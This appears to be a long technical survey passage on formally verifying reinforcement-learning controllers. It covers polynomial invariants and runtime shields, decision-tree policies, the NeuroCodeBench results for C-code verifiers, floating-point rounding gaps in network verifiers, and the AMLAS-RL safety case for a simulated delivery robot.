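A close imitation can still be unsafe, so the tool next looks for a polynomial E that meets three conditions:

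1. E is positive in every unsafe state.
2. E is zero or negative in every starting state.
3. E never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.

As with the docking certificates, E then never becomes positive during a run, so the states where E ≤ 0 form an invariant. For the cart with u = −0.5x, E = x² − 1 works. E is above 99 when the cart is more than 10 metres from the mark and at most 0 when it is within 1 metre. E never increases, because the cart only gets closer to the mark.

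The engineer sets only the highest power allowed in the polynomial E, usually four, and a solver finds the coefficients. The docking team instead trained a second network for this. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, the solver rewrites it as a sum of squares, for example x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1. If the solver finds no suitable E, the program may still be safe, because the invariant might need a shape that these polynomials cannot describe.

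### Adding a branch for each counterexample

Often the tool cannot prove a single linear rule safe for every starting state. It then picks one starting state and tries again on a smaller region around it, halving the region after each failure. Once a proof succeeds, the tool checks whether the invariant covers all the starting states. Any state left out is a counterexample, and the tool repeats the search around it, adding the new rule and its invariant to the program as another branch. "Counterexample" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere, because the state may be safe and only lack a proof.

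The branches can be combined because each invariant holds under its own rule. A pendulum in the second region stays there until it enters the first region, where the first rule applies. The loop ends when the regions cover every starting state, but this is not guaranteed to happen.

### The pendulum program

The pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright, turning at no more than 20 degrees per second. If only angles and speeds beyond 90 count as unsafe, the single rule quoted in the first section is enough. With a stricter limit of 23 degrees on the angle, the search took about 18 minutes and produced three rules, shown here with rounded numbers:

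```python
def act(angle, velocity):
    if E1(angle, velocity) <= 0:
        return -17.28 * angle - 10.09 * velocity
    elif E2(angle, velocity) <= 0:
        return -17.34 * angle - 10.74 * velocity
    elif E3(angle, velocity) <= 0:
        return -25.79 * angle - 16.25 * velocity
    else:
        abort()
```

E1 has 13 terms. For a pendulum at rest, most of them vanish, leaving

E₁ = 17533η⁴ + 6813η³ + 1928η² − 313,

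with η in radians. This is zero or negative from about −22.7 to 14.6 degrees. A pendulum at rest at 20 degrees is therefore outside the first region, so the program needs another branch. The same calculation puts the upper end of the second region at 17.4 degrees and that of the third at 22.1. The third rule, which pushes about one and a half times as hard, handles the pendulum at 20 degrees. None of the regions reaches 23 degrees in either direction.

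### Running the program alone or as a fallback

A proof about the program does not apply to the network it imitates. Suppose the cart's network outputs −0.5x almost everywhere but +20 when x is between 0.7000 and 0.7001. Comparing the network with the program u = −0.5x at a thousand random positions would probably miss this. The program would still be provably safe, but the network could send the cart more than 20 metres from the mark in one step.

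Engineers can avoid the problem by discarding the network and running only the program. To keep the network, they can use the program and its invariant as a shield, like the one in the cruise-control study. Before each step, the shield uses the plant model to predict the state that the network's action would produce. If that state lies in the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action. In the example, the shield would predict a position of 20.7, outside the invariant from −1 to 1, and use the program's command of −0.35. The guarantee covers the combination of network and program, provided the model is accurate.

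Zhu and colleagues tested 15 benchmarks with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven, the network was never unsafe and the program never intervened. The table shows the other eight. "Steps to settle" is the average time the system took to reach a steady state.

| Benchmark | State variables | Branches | Unsafe runs, network alone | Interventions | Added running time | Steps to settle, network with fallback | Steps to settle, program alone |
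|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
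| Oscillator | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The fallback prevented every unsafe run. Even on the oscillator, it intervened in less than 2% of steps, although about a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. Using it added 2% to 21% to the running time across all 15 benchmarks. The program alone always took more steps to settle than the protected network, from 3% more for an electric motor to three and a half times as many for self-driving.

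These intervention counts may not be typical. In a separate experiment on the pendulum, also with polynomials of degree four, the fallback intervened 40,542 times, compared with 65. For self-driving, it intervened 128,851 times, compared with 236. The paper does not explain the difference.

A fallback is also quicker to replace than a network. When the researchers made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, the existing network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. The tool found a new fallback in under ten minutes, whereas training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes. The new fallback intervened 8,748 times and prevented the failures.

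This method adds the fallback after training, so it does not protect a physical machine while the network is still learning. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) use a fallback from the start. The network trains with the fallback in place for a while, then their tool fits a new fallback to the improved policy and proves it safe, and the cycle repeats. Updating the fallback matters because a fixed one can block actions that the network needs to try. Someone still has to build the first fallback by hand and supply worst-case bounds on the plant's behaviour.

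### Decision trees and networks made of linear pieces

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes an earlier method, VIPER, which imitates the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. VIPER repeatedly runs the current tree, records which action the network would have chosen in each state, and trains a new tree on all the states and actions recorded so far. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. For the video game Pong, this weighting reduced the tree needed for a perfect score from 7,967 nodes to 769.

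In VIPER, verification starts after the tree is finished. On a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree scored perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added a node for this case, and Z3 then proved that the tree never loses. The original network did not fail in this case, so the imitation had introduced the fault. Neither a proof nor a counterexample for the program can therefore be assumed to apply to the network.

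Their safety proof for balancing a pole on a cart was much weaker because it covered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the motion.

A network can also have a structure that makes imitation unnecessary. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, published in 2023, divide the state space into boxes. Their network receives only the current box and returns the coefficients of a linear formula, which then computes the action from the exact state. In one example with two state variables and four boxes, the formula for the box where both are negative is about

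a = −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂.

After training, the engineer reads off one formula per box. Together these formulas compute the same function as the network, so a proof about them also holds for the network, apart from rounding. Verification was up to 438 times faster than for ordinary networks, and the method handled a task with 12 state variables. However, the number of boxes can grow quickly, since halving the range of each of 12 variables already gives 4,096 boxes.

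### Verifiable policies in 2026

Decision trees have since become easier to train and check, but full proofs remain difficult even for small tasks. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trains trees directly with PPO. Each leaf assigns one action to a box of states. The verifier uses reachability analysis and splits the set of states along these boxes at every step.

A verifier checked six CartPole decision trees with nearly perfect scores, three of them made with VIPER. All six passed a ten-step check, but the verifier could not prove any safe for 200 steps. One VIPER tree failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss these failures.

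König and colleagues also use failed proofs to improve a tree. They trace each violation back several steps and start half of the new training episodes from that earlier state. On CartPole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93. The same loop without these starting states reached at least 85, so much of the gain probably came from further training and repeated checks. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, and 40 of the 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory.

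The results were better on MountainCarContinuous, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, the final tree provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Without the special starting states, 46 runs succeeded.

Other researchers have language models write the policy as code. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a model write and revise Python controllers for a simulated steel-rolling mill. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) lists the possibility of formal verification as an advantage of such code. But readable code can still be unsafe, as the cart's one-line program was with the wrong weight. Free-form Python can also contain loops and other constructs that make it much harder to verify than a linear template.

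### What engineers gain and what they give up

An engineer can trace the purpose of every rule in the pendulum program. Each rule keeps the state inside its region, which excludes angles beyond 23 degrees. Aviation regulations require something similar of each line of code. The signs also make sense, since the program pushes against the lean. The conditions are harder to follow, because nobody can check a 13-term polynomial by eye, so the engineer has to trust the solver.

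Larger programs lose much of this advantage. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a simulated running robot has 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can look up the rules behind one decision of a deep tree but cannot work through the whole computation. *DiPRL* (2026), which presents another way to learn programs, leaves open whether its programs are easier to understand.

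The loss in performance varies. The running robot's tree earned about 4% less reward than the network. In a racing simulator, a program took 61 seconds for a lap that the network drove in 54, and 158 seconds on another track where the network took 109. However, the programs finished on unfamiliar tracks where the networks crashed.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs were more reliable because they drove more slowly, and trained new networks with less reward for speed. These networks took 77 seconds for the first lap, and about 70% of those that had learned the training track could also complete an unfamiliar one. The programs' reliability may therefore come more from driving slowly than from being programs, and engineers might get some of that reliability from a network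 by changing its reward.

All these methods are poorly suited to image inputs. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients for the pendulum's two variables and 4,845 for the eight-car platoon's 16. It would have more than 10¹⁶ coefficients for the four frames of 84 by 84 pixels that PPO programs read in Atari games. A closed-loop proof would also need a plant model that predicts how every pixel changes.

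When the controller's input is an image, researchers usually reduce it to a few meaningful numbers first. Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for Pong reads seven values extracted from the screen, such as the position and speed of the ball. In more recent work, a separate trained network often locates the objects. A proof about the program then assumes that this network is correct, so if it misplaces the ball, the paddle can miss even though the proof is valid.

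## NeuroCodeBench: verifying the C code that runs on the device

Most of the proofs so far treat the controller as a formula over exact numbers. A device instead runs a program, usually generated by a tool from the trained network, that stores every number with a limited number of digits. The program can fail in ways the formula cannot, such as reading past the end of an array, taking too long to compute a command, or rounding a command to the wrong side of a limit.

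### From a trained network to C

Engineers usually train networks in PyTorch or TensorFlow, libraries that mix several programming languages and are hard to analyse as a whole. To run a network on a small device, they export it to a file, often in the ONNX format. The file describes the layers and stores the weights. Converters such as onnx2c then turn it into a self-contained C program with the weights written in as constants.

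For example, a network with two ReLUs can compute the cart's safe command, since −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) = −0.5x. In C it might look like this:

```c
static const float W1[2] = { 1.0f, -1.0f};
static const float W2[2] = {-0.5f,  0.5f};

float act(float x) {
    float h[2], u = 0.0f;
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++)
        h[i] = fmaxf(W1[i] * x, 0.0f);
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++)
        u += W2[i] * h[i];
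    return u;
}
```

The first loop computes the ReLUs and the second computes their weighted sum. An ONNX file does not necessarily specify the order in which to add the terms, so the converter has to set one.

### What ordinary static analysis can prove

C does not check that an index lies inside its array. If the first loop ran one step too far, the program would access `h[2]`, which does not exist. The C standard calls this undefined behaviour, meaning that it sets no rules for what happens next, so the program might crash, return nonsense or appear to work.

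Astrée, an analyser for embedded C, looks for such errors by computing a set that contains every value each variable can take. In the cart's code, i is 0 or 1 whenever it is used as an index, so every access stays inside the arrays. If x lies between −10 and 10, each `h[i]` lies between 0 and 10 and u between −5 and 5, far below the largest number the format can hold. According to *Field-Sensitive Value Analysis of Embedded C Programs*, Astrée finds every overflow, division by zero and out-of-bounds access, though it may raise false alarms. It has proved industrial programs of several hundred thousand lines free of these errors within hours. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) adds that the result holds only for the platform described in Astrée's settings, which specify details such as integer size.

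The cart's code is an easy case because every array has a fixed size. The same kind of analysis can fail on general-purpose libraries, which have to accept arrays of any size. *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023) describes a buffer overflow in TensorFlow that depends on a caller passing an oversized array as the second argument. The analyser Cppcheck could not follow the program's control flow well enough to catch it. Infer tracks the possible ranges of indices and array sizes, but its analysis was also too weak to catch the overflow.

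Fixed sizes also help with timing. Both loops in the cart's code run exactly twice, so the program must finish, and an analyser can bound its worst-case execution time by adding up the longest time each instruction might take. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) presents a tool that generates C code for this kind of analysis and tests it on Patmos, a processor built to have predictable timing. In a case study with a model race car, the controller had to respond within 100 milliseconds. Without a special library, this could not be guaranteed, because the running time of floating-point operations was too hard to predict. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extend ACETONE, a code generator for aircraft systems, to the harder problem of several processor cores working on one network. Their extension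 plans in advance which core computes which part.

As before, none of these checks can distinguish the safe cart from the dangerous one, whose code differs only in the order of the two numbers in `W2`. They can also miss a broken sensor. If the sensor returns NaN ("not a number"), C's `fmaxf` returns its other argument, 0. Both ReLUs are then 0, and the cart stands still without any error message.

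### A function that should never decrease

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. Between 8 and 16 it is about 0.00000095, and between 16 and 32 about 0.0000019. When an exact result falls between two neighbours, the processor normally rounds to the nearer one or, in a tie, to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

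Manino and colleagues show how this affects SoftSign, an activation function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign divides x by |x| + 1, and in exact arithmetic it never decreases. For positive x it equals 1 − 1/(x + 1), which grows with x. The table shows what the C expression `x / (fabsf(x) + 1.0f)` returns for four consecutive 32-bit numbers. The first and last rows are the paper's counterexample, and the two between them follow from the same rounding rule.

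| x | Exact x + 1 | Stored x + 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.93750000 |
| 15.00000095 | 16.00000095 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 0.93750000 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

Floating-point numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so every second value of x + 1 falls halfway between two of them. In the second row the tie rounds down, which makes the divisor too small and the output too large. In the last row it rounds up, and the output is lower than at 15.

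The drop is only 0.00000006. A requirement met with some margin, such as a command that stays at least 0.001 below its limit, would still hold. But "never decreases" allows no drop, so a verifier that works with exact numbers would prove a property that the C code violates. In a whole network, later layers can enlarge such errors or cancel them.

### The order of a sum

Rounding also means that the order of additions matters. At 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 produces a tie, which rounds back to 16,777,216. Therefore

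(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

A neuron with 256 inputs adds 256 products, and different programs add them in different orders. Parallel hardware can split the sum into parts and combine them in an order that changes from run to run, so the same network may give slightly different outputs for the same input on the same machine.

IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires the basic operations and the square root to return the exact result, correctly rounded. It only recommends that languages provide functions such as the exponential, which many activation functions need. The 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of even addition to each implementation. A network that uses functions such as the exponential can therefore give different results with two maths libraries, even when the C code is identical.

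### 912 programs with known answers

Software verifiers, a different class of tool from network verifiers such as Marabou, analyse C programs and can take rounding into account. NeuroCodeBench tests how well they do this on network code. Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, released a first version with 607 tasks. Version 2.0 has 912, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each task is a small C program. For the cart it would be:

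```c
int main() {
    float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    __VERIFIER_assume(x >= -10.0f && x <= 10.0f);
    float u = act(x);
    if (u < -5.0f || u > 5.0f)
        reach_error();
}
```

The first line of `main` allows any 32-bit number, and the second excludes those outside the permitted range. The verifier must prove that none of the remaining numbers leads to `reach_error`, or find one that does.

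Testing verifiers fairly requires knowing the right answers. For functions of a single number, Manino and colleagues tried all of the roughly 4 billion possible inputs. They designed other tasks so that the answer follows from the construction. One group consists of networks that encode logic puzzles, like the networks in the Reluplex proof that verification is NP-complete. While building them, the team found a mistake in that proof. Its extra ReLUs were supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1, but the published condition holds for every input between 0 and 1. They repaired the construction by replacing the condition with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds only at 0 and 1.

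The team ran eight verifiers, using the versions that competed in SV-COMP 2024, the annual competition for software verifiers. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per task. In the table, a false alarm is an "unsafe" verdict on a safe program, and a false proof is a "safe" verdict on an unsafe one.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict | Correct on the 296 learned controllers |
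|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 | 80 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 | 0 |

On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%. On the rest, they ran out of time or memory, or stopped without an answer. CBMC produced almost half of the correct verdicts. ESBMC solved the most tasks among the tools that made no mistakes. Everyone who wrote the benchmark also helps develop ESBMC, although they ran the competition version unchanged.

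A false alarm wastes a safety engineer's time, but the engineer can expose it by running the program on the tool's counterexample, if there is one. CBMC and ESBMC supply complete counterexamples, while Pinaka does not. A false proof is harder to catch because it comes with no counterexample to run. PeSCo produced all ten false proofs, all on the logic-puzzle networks, and they make up 29% of its "safe" verdicts.

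Many of the false alarms seem to come from the maths library. CBMC has no model of how functions such as the exponential behave, so it usually assumes that they can return any number, or any number in some plausible range. It can then report a counterexample that depends on a value the function could never return. When the team supplied the source code of MUSL, an open-source C library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25. But PeSCo's false proofs rose from 10 to 27, and 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer stopped giving any verdicts.

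Size is the other obstacle. The tools solved 42% of the tasks on single layers, but less than 10% of the tasks in each group of complete networks. ESBMC could find counterexamples in somewhat larger networks than it could prove safe. It solved 16 of the 108 tasks on networks with a limited rate of change. Ten of these involved the smallest networks, with four neurons per layer, and the correct answer for the other six, on larger networks, was "unsafe".

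### The learned controllers in the benchmark

The 296 reinforcement learning tasks come from three trained controllers. One balances a pole on a cart, another brings an aircraft into formation with a second aircraft, and the third docks a spacecraft. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 27% of these tasks without a mistake, and the other seven tools solved none. The network verifiers in VNN-COMP 2022, which treat numbers as exact, had already produced answers for all 296 tasks.

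Those answers are also the source of the labels, which are not equally reliable. For the 193 "unsafe" tasks, the team ran the C program on the known counterexample and confirmed that it violates the property. The other 103 are labelled "safe" only because verifiers that ignore rounding classified them that way, and Manino and colleagues acknowledge that the translation to C loses any guarantee that this is right. If rounding causes a violation in one of these programs, the benchmark would mark a tool wrong for finding it. The opposite change did occur in two of 208 "unsafe" tasks from the same competition, a set that includes a few on other kinds of network. Their counterexamples no longer worked in C, so the team removed both tasks.

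People can also make mistakes when writing the property. In the first version of the benchmark, two docking tasks contained a number that was missing its exponent, so no input satisfied the precondition. A property that applies to no inputs is always true, yet one of the two tasks was labelled "unsafe". The SV-COMP community found the error while preparing the 2024 competition.

All the tasks concern open-loop properties, but a closed-loop proof for the deployed controller would need the same ability at every step.

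### Uneven progress

The benchmark also exposed a fault in ESBMC. Manino and colleagues ran old versions of the tool on NeuroCodeBench 2.0 and found that the 2022 version had declared 234 unsafe programs safe because it implemented k-induction incorrectly. This is the technique of looking several steps ahead that the docking researchers also used. Nobody noticed the fault until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2024 version gave no wrong verdicts, but its correct verdicts fell to 162, from 436 the year before. The 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts and ten false proofs. The 2026 version gave no wrong verdicts but only 114 correct ones.

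Other developers also fixed their tools after the first benchmark came out. Version 2.0 joined the official SV-COMP collection in 2026, and some verifiers have improved since then, though by less than in 2024.

### A sound proof about the wrong network

If software verifiers cannot yet handle a controller's C code, an engineer may fall back on a network verifier, but a proof that ignores rounding may not hold for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show why in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the device might produce.

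A verifier can allow for its own rounding and still have only the first quality. Suppose it computes 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 from left to right with interval arithmetic, rounding every bound outwards. The resulting interval contains only 1, the exact answer. If the device adds the 1 first, it gets 0, which is outside the proven interval. If the verifier had used the device's order, it would have got the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both answers.

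A verifier could cover every possible order by finding the ones that give the smallest and largest results, but sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find them, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard. They tested eight network verifiers, including a version of CROWN and two tools that their developers describe as sound under floating-point arithmetic. None covered every output that the test networks could produce. Someone who controls the network or the device can exploit this gap.

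Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much the gap matters for ordinary networks, using three image classifiers and a formally verified certifier that computes exactly. The certifier guarantees that no change to an image within a given distance alters the network's answer. Murray found counterexamples on all three networks, but only for guarantees covering distances of about a millionth or less. Murray also searched at the distances people normally use and found none.

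This is reassuring about typical classifiers, but a controller's proof can have a much smaller margin. The docking certificates guarantee that a quantity falls by at least 0.0000001 per step. Rounding a thrust near 1 newton just once can change the thrust by about 0.00000003 newtons, and the network performs hundreds of operations that round their results. Whether these errors could reverse the guaranteed fall depends on how strongly the thrust affects the certificate. The proof uses exact numbers and does not examine this effect.

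### Making the proof fit the device

One option is to replace floating point with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole number of small units, such as 1/65,536. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as every total fits in the available space. Multiplications still round, but by a known maximum amount. Szász and colleagues mention this approach as a way to make practically sound verification possible, and the cruise controller's fixed-point code is an example. The main drawback is a smaller range. A 32-bit integer with this unit can represent values only up to about 32,768, so it becomes essential to prove that no sum overflows.

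Another approach is to make the execution deterministic. If the device always performs the same operations in the same order, with the same precision and rounding, a verifier can copy those steps. Szász and colleagues prove that, for sums, interval bounds computed this way contain the device's result. C code for a single processor core nearly meets this condition because the program sets the order of operations, but the compiler must preserve it. Many compilers can also change the result by merging a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Determinism also rules out parallel methods whose order varies.

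Murray takes a third approach and bounds the rounding error. A classifier gives each class a score. Suppose the winning score leads another by a margin m, and that in exact arithmetic the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Without rounding, no input within distance ε can change the answer if m > Lε for every other class.

The program on the device has no useful constant L, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Between the first two rows of the SoftSign table, the output changes 16 times as fast as the true slope allows. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's L and subtracts two error terms:

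m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds how far rounding can shift the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds the shift at every input within distance ε. With a margin of 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the exact check leaves 0.4 to spare. If E₁ and E₂ are each 0.01, this falls to 0.38 and the guarantee still holds, but if they are each 0.25, the check fails.

The method computes the error terms one layer at a time. It first checks that nothing can overflow, then multiplies the previous layer's error by the largest factor by which this layer can amplify it, and adds the new rounding error. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the new error is at most (1 + 2⁻²⁴)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 256 products, (1 + 2⁻²⁴)ⁿ − 1 is about 0.000015. The bound holds for any order of addition, so the order can vary between runs on the device. Murray's machine-checked proof in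 Rocq covers only one fixed order.

Allowing for rounding reduced the share of certified images from 95.7% to 95.5% on handwritten digits. Four of the other five models lost between 1 and 6 percentage points. The fifth, a classifier for small colour photographs, fell from 46% to 19%. Running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual differences raised its share to 33%. With 16-bit numbers, which some accelerators use to save time and memory, the method certified no images. The method took between 2 and 16 milliseconds per image.

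Murray counts two older verifiers, DeepZ and DeepPoly, among the tools that are sound for floating-point execution, but both missed possible outputs in the earlier tests by Szász and colleagues. The two works probably differ on which executions a verifier has to cover, since Szász and colleagues allow the device to use a different precision from the verifier.

Murray's guarantee is incomplete because the theory does not cover merged operations or special-purpose hardware routines, and the certifier that applies it is an unverified Python program. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT. This adds little risk of errors in the individual proof steps, because Rocq checks each one, but Murray still had to confirm that the definitions and theorems were stated correctly.

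The certificates apply only to classifiers and to small regions around chosen inputs. For a controller, the layer-by-layer error bound could still show that rounding error stays within the margin left by a proof that assumes exact arithmetic, such as the 0.1 in the first section's example. Calculating this bound would be much easier than using CBMC to analyze every rounding step in the network's C code.

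## A wheeled robot's safety case and what the standards ask for

A bound on rounding error, a clean report on the training code and a closed-loop proof each establish only one link between the safety requirement and the device. Somebody still has to decide whether the device may operate, and safety engineers base that decision on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument splits a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. For example, the claim "this delivery robot is acceptably safe in this warehouse" might rest on the claim "it collides on at most one mission in ten", which rests in turn on test results and a reason to believe that the tests resemble real missions.

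*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for building a safety case for a learned component. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known right answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the stages to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL and applies them to a simulated robot.

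### The robot and the six stages

The robot has two driven wheels and must carry goods to a destination. Its surroundings contain one obstacle and eight zones that could damage the goods, all in random places. The policy reads 48 range sensors and sets the speed of each wheel. The energy supply lasts 250 time steps.

A hazard study produced three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** The robot reaches the destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
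- **SR2:** It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- **SR3:** It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The published wording of SR3 is ambiguous, but the team checked it this way. Few operators would accept a collision on one mission in ten.

| Stage | What it produces for the robot | Checks that could supply evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The three requirements | Expert review |
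| 2. Requirements | The requirements in a form that engineers can test | Review of the formal properties |
| 3. Data | Plans for training, internal tests and verification | Checks of the simulator's code |
| 4. Learning | Reward, policy, development log, internal test results | Static analysis of the training code, comparison of implementations |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results, formal results | Network verification, closed-loop proof |
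| 6. Deployment | Integration tests, log of erroneous behaviour | Verification of the inference code, run-time monitor |

Imrie and colleagues place formal methods only at the fifth stage and suggest a shield at the sixth. The other checks in the last column are compatible with AMLAS but not part of it. For example, AMLAS requires developers to justify their choice of tools in the development log, and a report from a checker like DRLinter could support that justification.

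The third stage changes most for reinforcement learning. A supervised network learns from a fixed data set, which engineers can inspect in advance, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its data as it acts. AMLAS-RL therefore replaces the data sets with plans. The simulator has to behave like the real world, cover the expected operating conditions and give the policy the same kind of readings as the real sensors. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it.

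At the fifth stage, the team must verify every requirement by testing, formal verification or both. If it uses formal verification, it must justify in writing that the formal property captures the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof of robustness to pixel changes below 0.06 is little evidence of how a network performs in rain. The team must also show that its formal model represents the network and its surroundings well enough. The guidance does not develop this part of the argument, although proofs that assume an exact model of the plant or ignore rounding are weakest here.

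### What the robot's test results support

The developers trained the policy with DDPG and tested it on 1,000 missions. The verification team ran 500 missions with random starts and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 simulated missions to build a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state, and analysed the chain with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

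| | Requirement | Internal tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 on each mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the robot meets its requirements in general but fails SR1 and SR2 near the obstacle, so the team should return to the third stage. The evidence for both findings is weaker than they suggest. With 304 successes in 500 missions, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 56.5% to 65%. It would take roughly 10,000 missions at the observed rate of 60.8% to give good evidence that the true rate exceeds 60%. The lower rate near the obstacle could also be due to chance. SR3 has better support, because with 27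 collisions in 500 missions, the upper end of the interval for the collision rate is below 8%.

SR2 limits every mission, but the team measured an average across missions. An average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones is possible even if half the missions spend 31 steps there and the other half spend none. To assess SR2, the team would need to measure the share of missions that exceed 20 steps.

PRISM's agreement with the tests adds little evidence because, for the questions in the table, the model check is equivalent to another batch of tests. The team estimated the chain's probabilities from the 5,000 simulated missions. A chain built by counting transitions in finished runs reproduces the averages of those runs exactly, provided it starts from the same mix of states. For example, if 3,020 of the 5,000 missions reached the destination, the chain gives a probability of 60.4%.

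### Why code that follows its design can be unsafe

Suppose a collision costs the robot 100 points and a shortcut past the obstacle gains 10. If the shortcut adds a probability p of collision, taking it changes the expected reward by

10 − 100p,

which is positive whenever p is below 0.1. With p = 0.05, the best policy takes the shortcut and collides on one mission in 20 as a result. As with the cart that earned a reward for entering a forbidden state, correct code and perfect training don't help, because the design treats a collision as a cost that a large enough gain can outweigh.

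Such a policy can violate even a loose requirement like SR3. If a mission offers two shortcuts that each add an 8% chance of collision, each may be worth taking on its own, but taking both brings the chance of a collision to about 15%.

A larger collision penalty makes the robot accept less risk, but it can also make learning harder. To rule out a shortcut that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of collision, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 points. Early in training, the robot might still collide on 5% of its attempts. If reaching the destination earns 50 points, an attempt at that penalty loses about 450 points on average, while standing still loses nothing.

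The study's actual reward has a similar mismatch with SR2. The robot gains points for getting closer to the destination, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for a collision. Two missions with 15 steps each in unsafe zones receive the same total penalty for those steps as one mission with 30 and one with none, although only the second pair breaks the requirement. The policy also can't detect when the robot is approaching the limit, because its 48 inputs are all current range readings and don't include the time spent in unsafe zones or the energy left.

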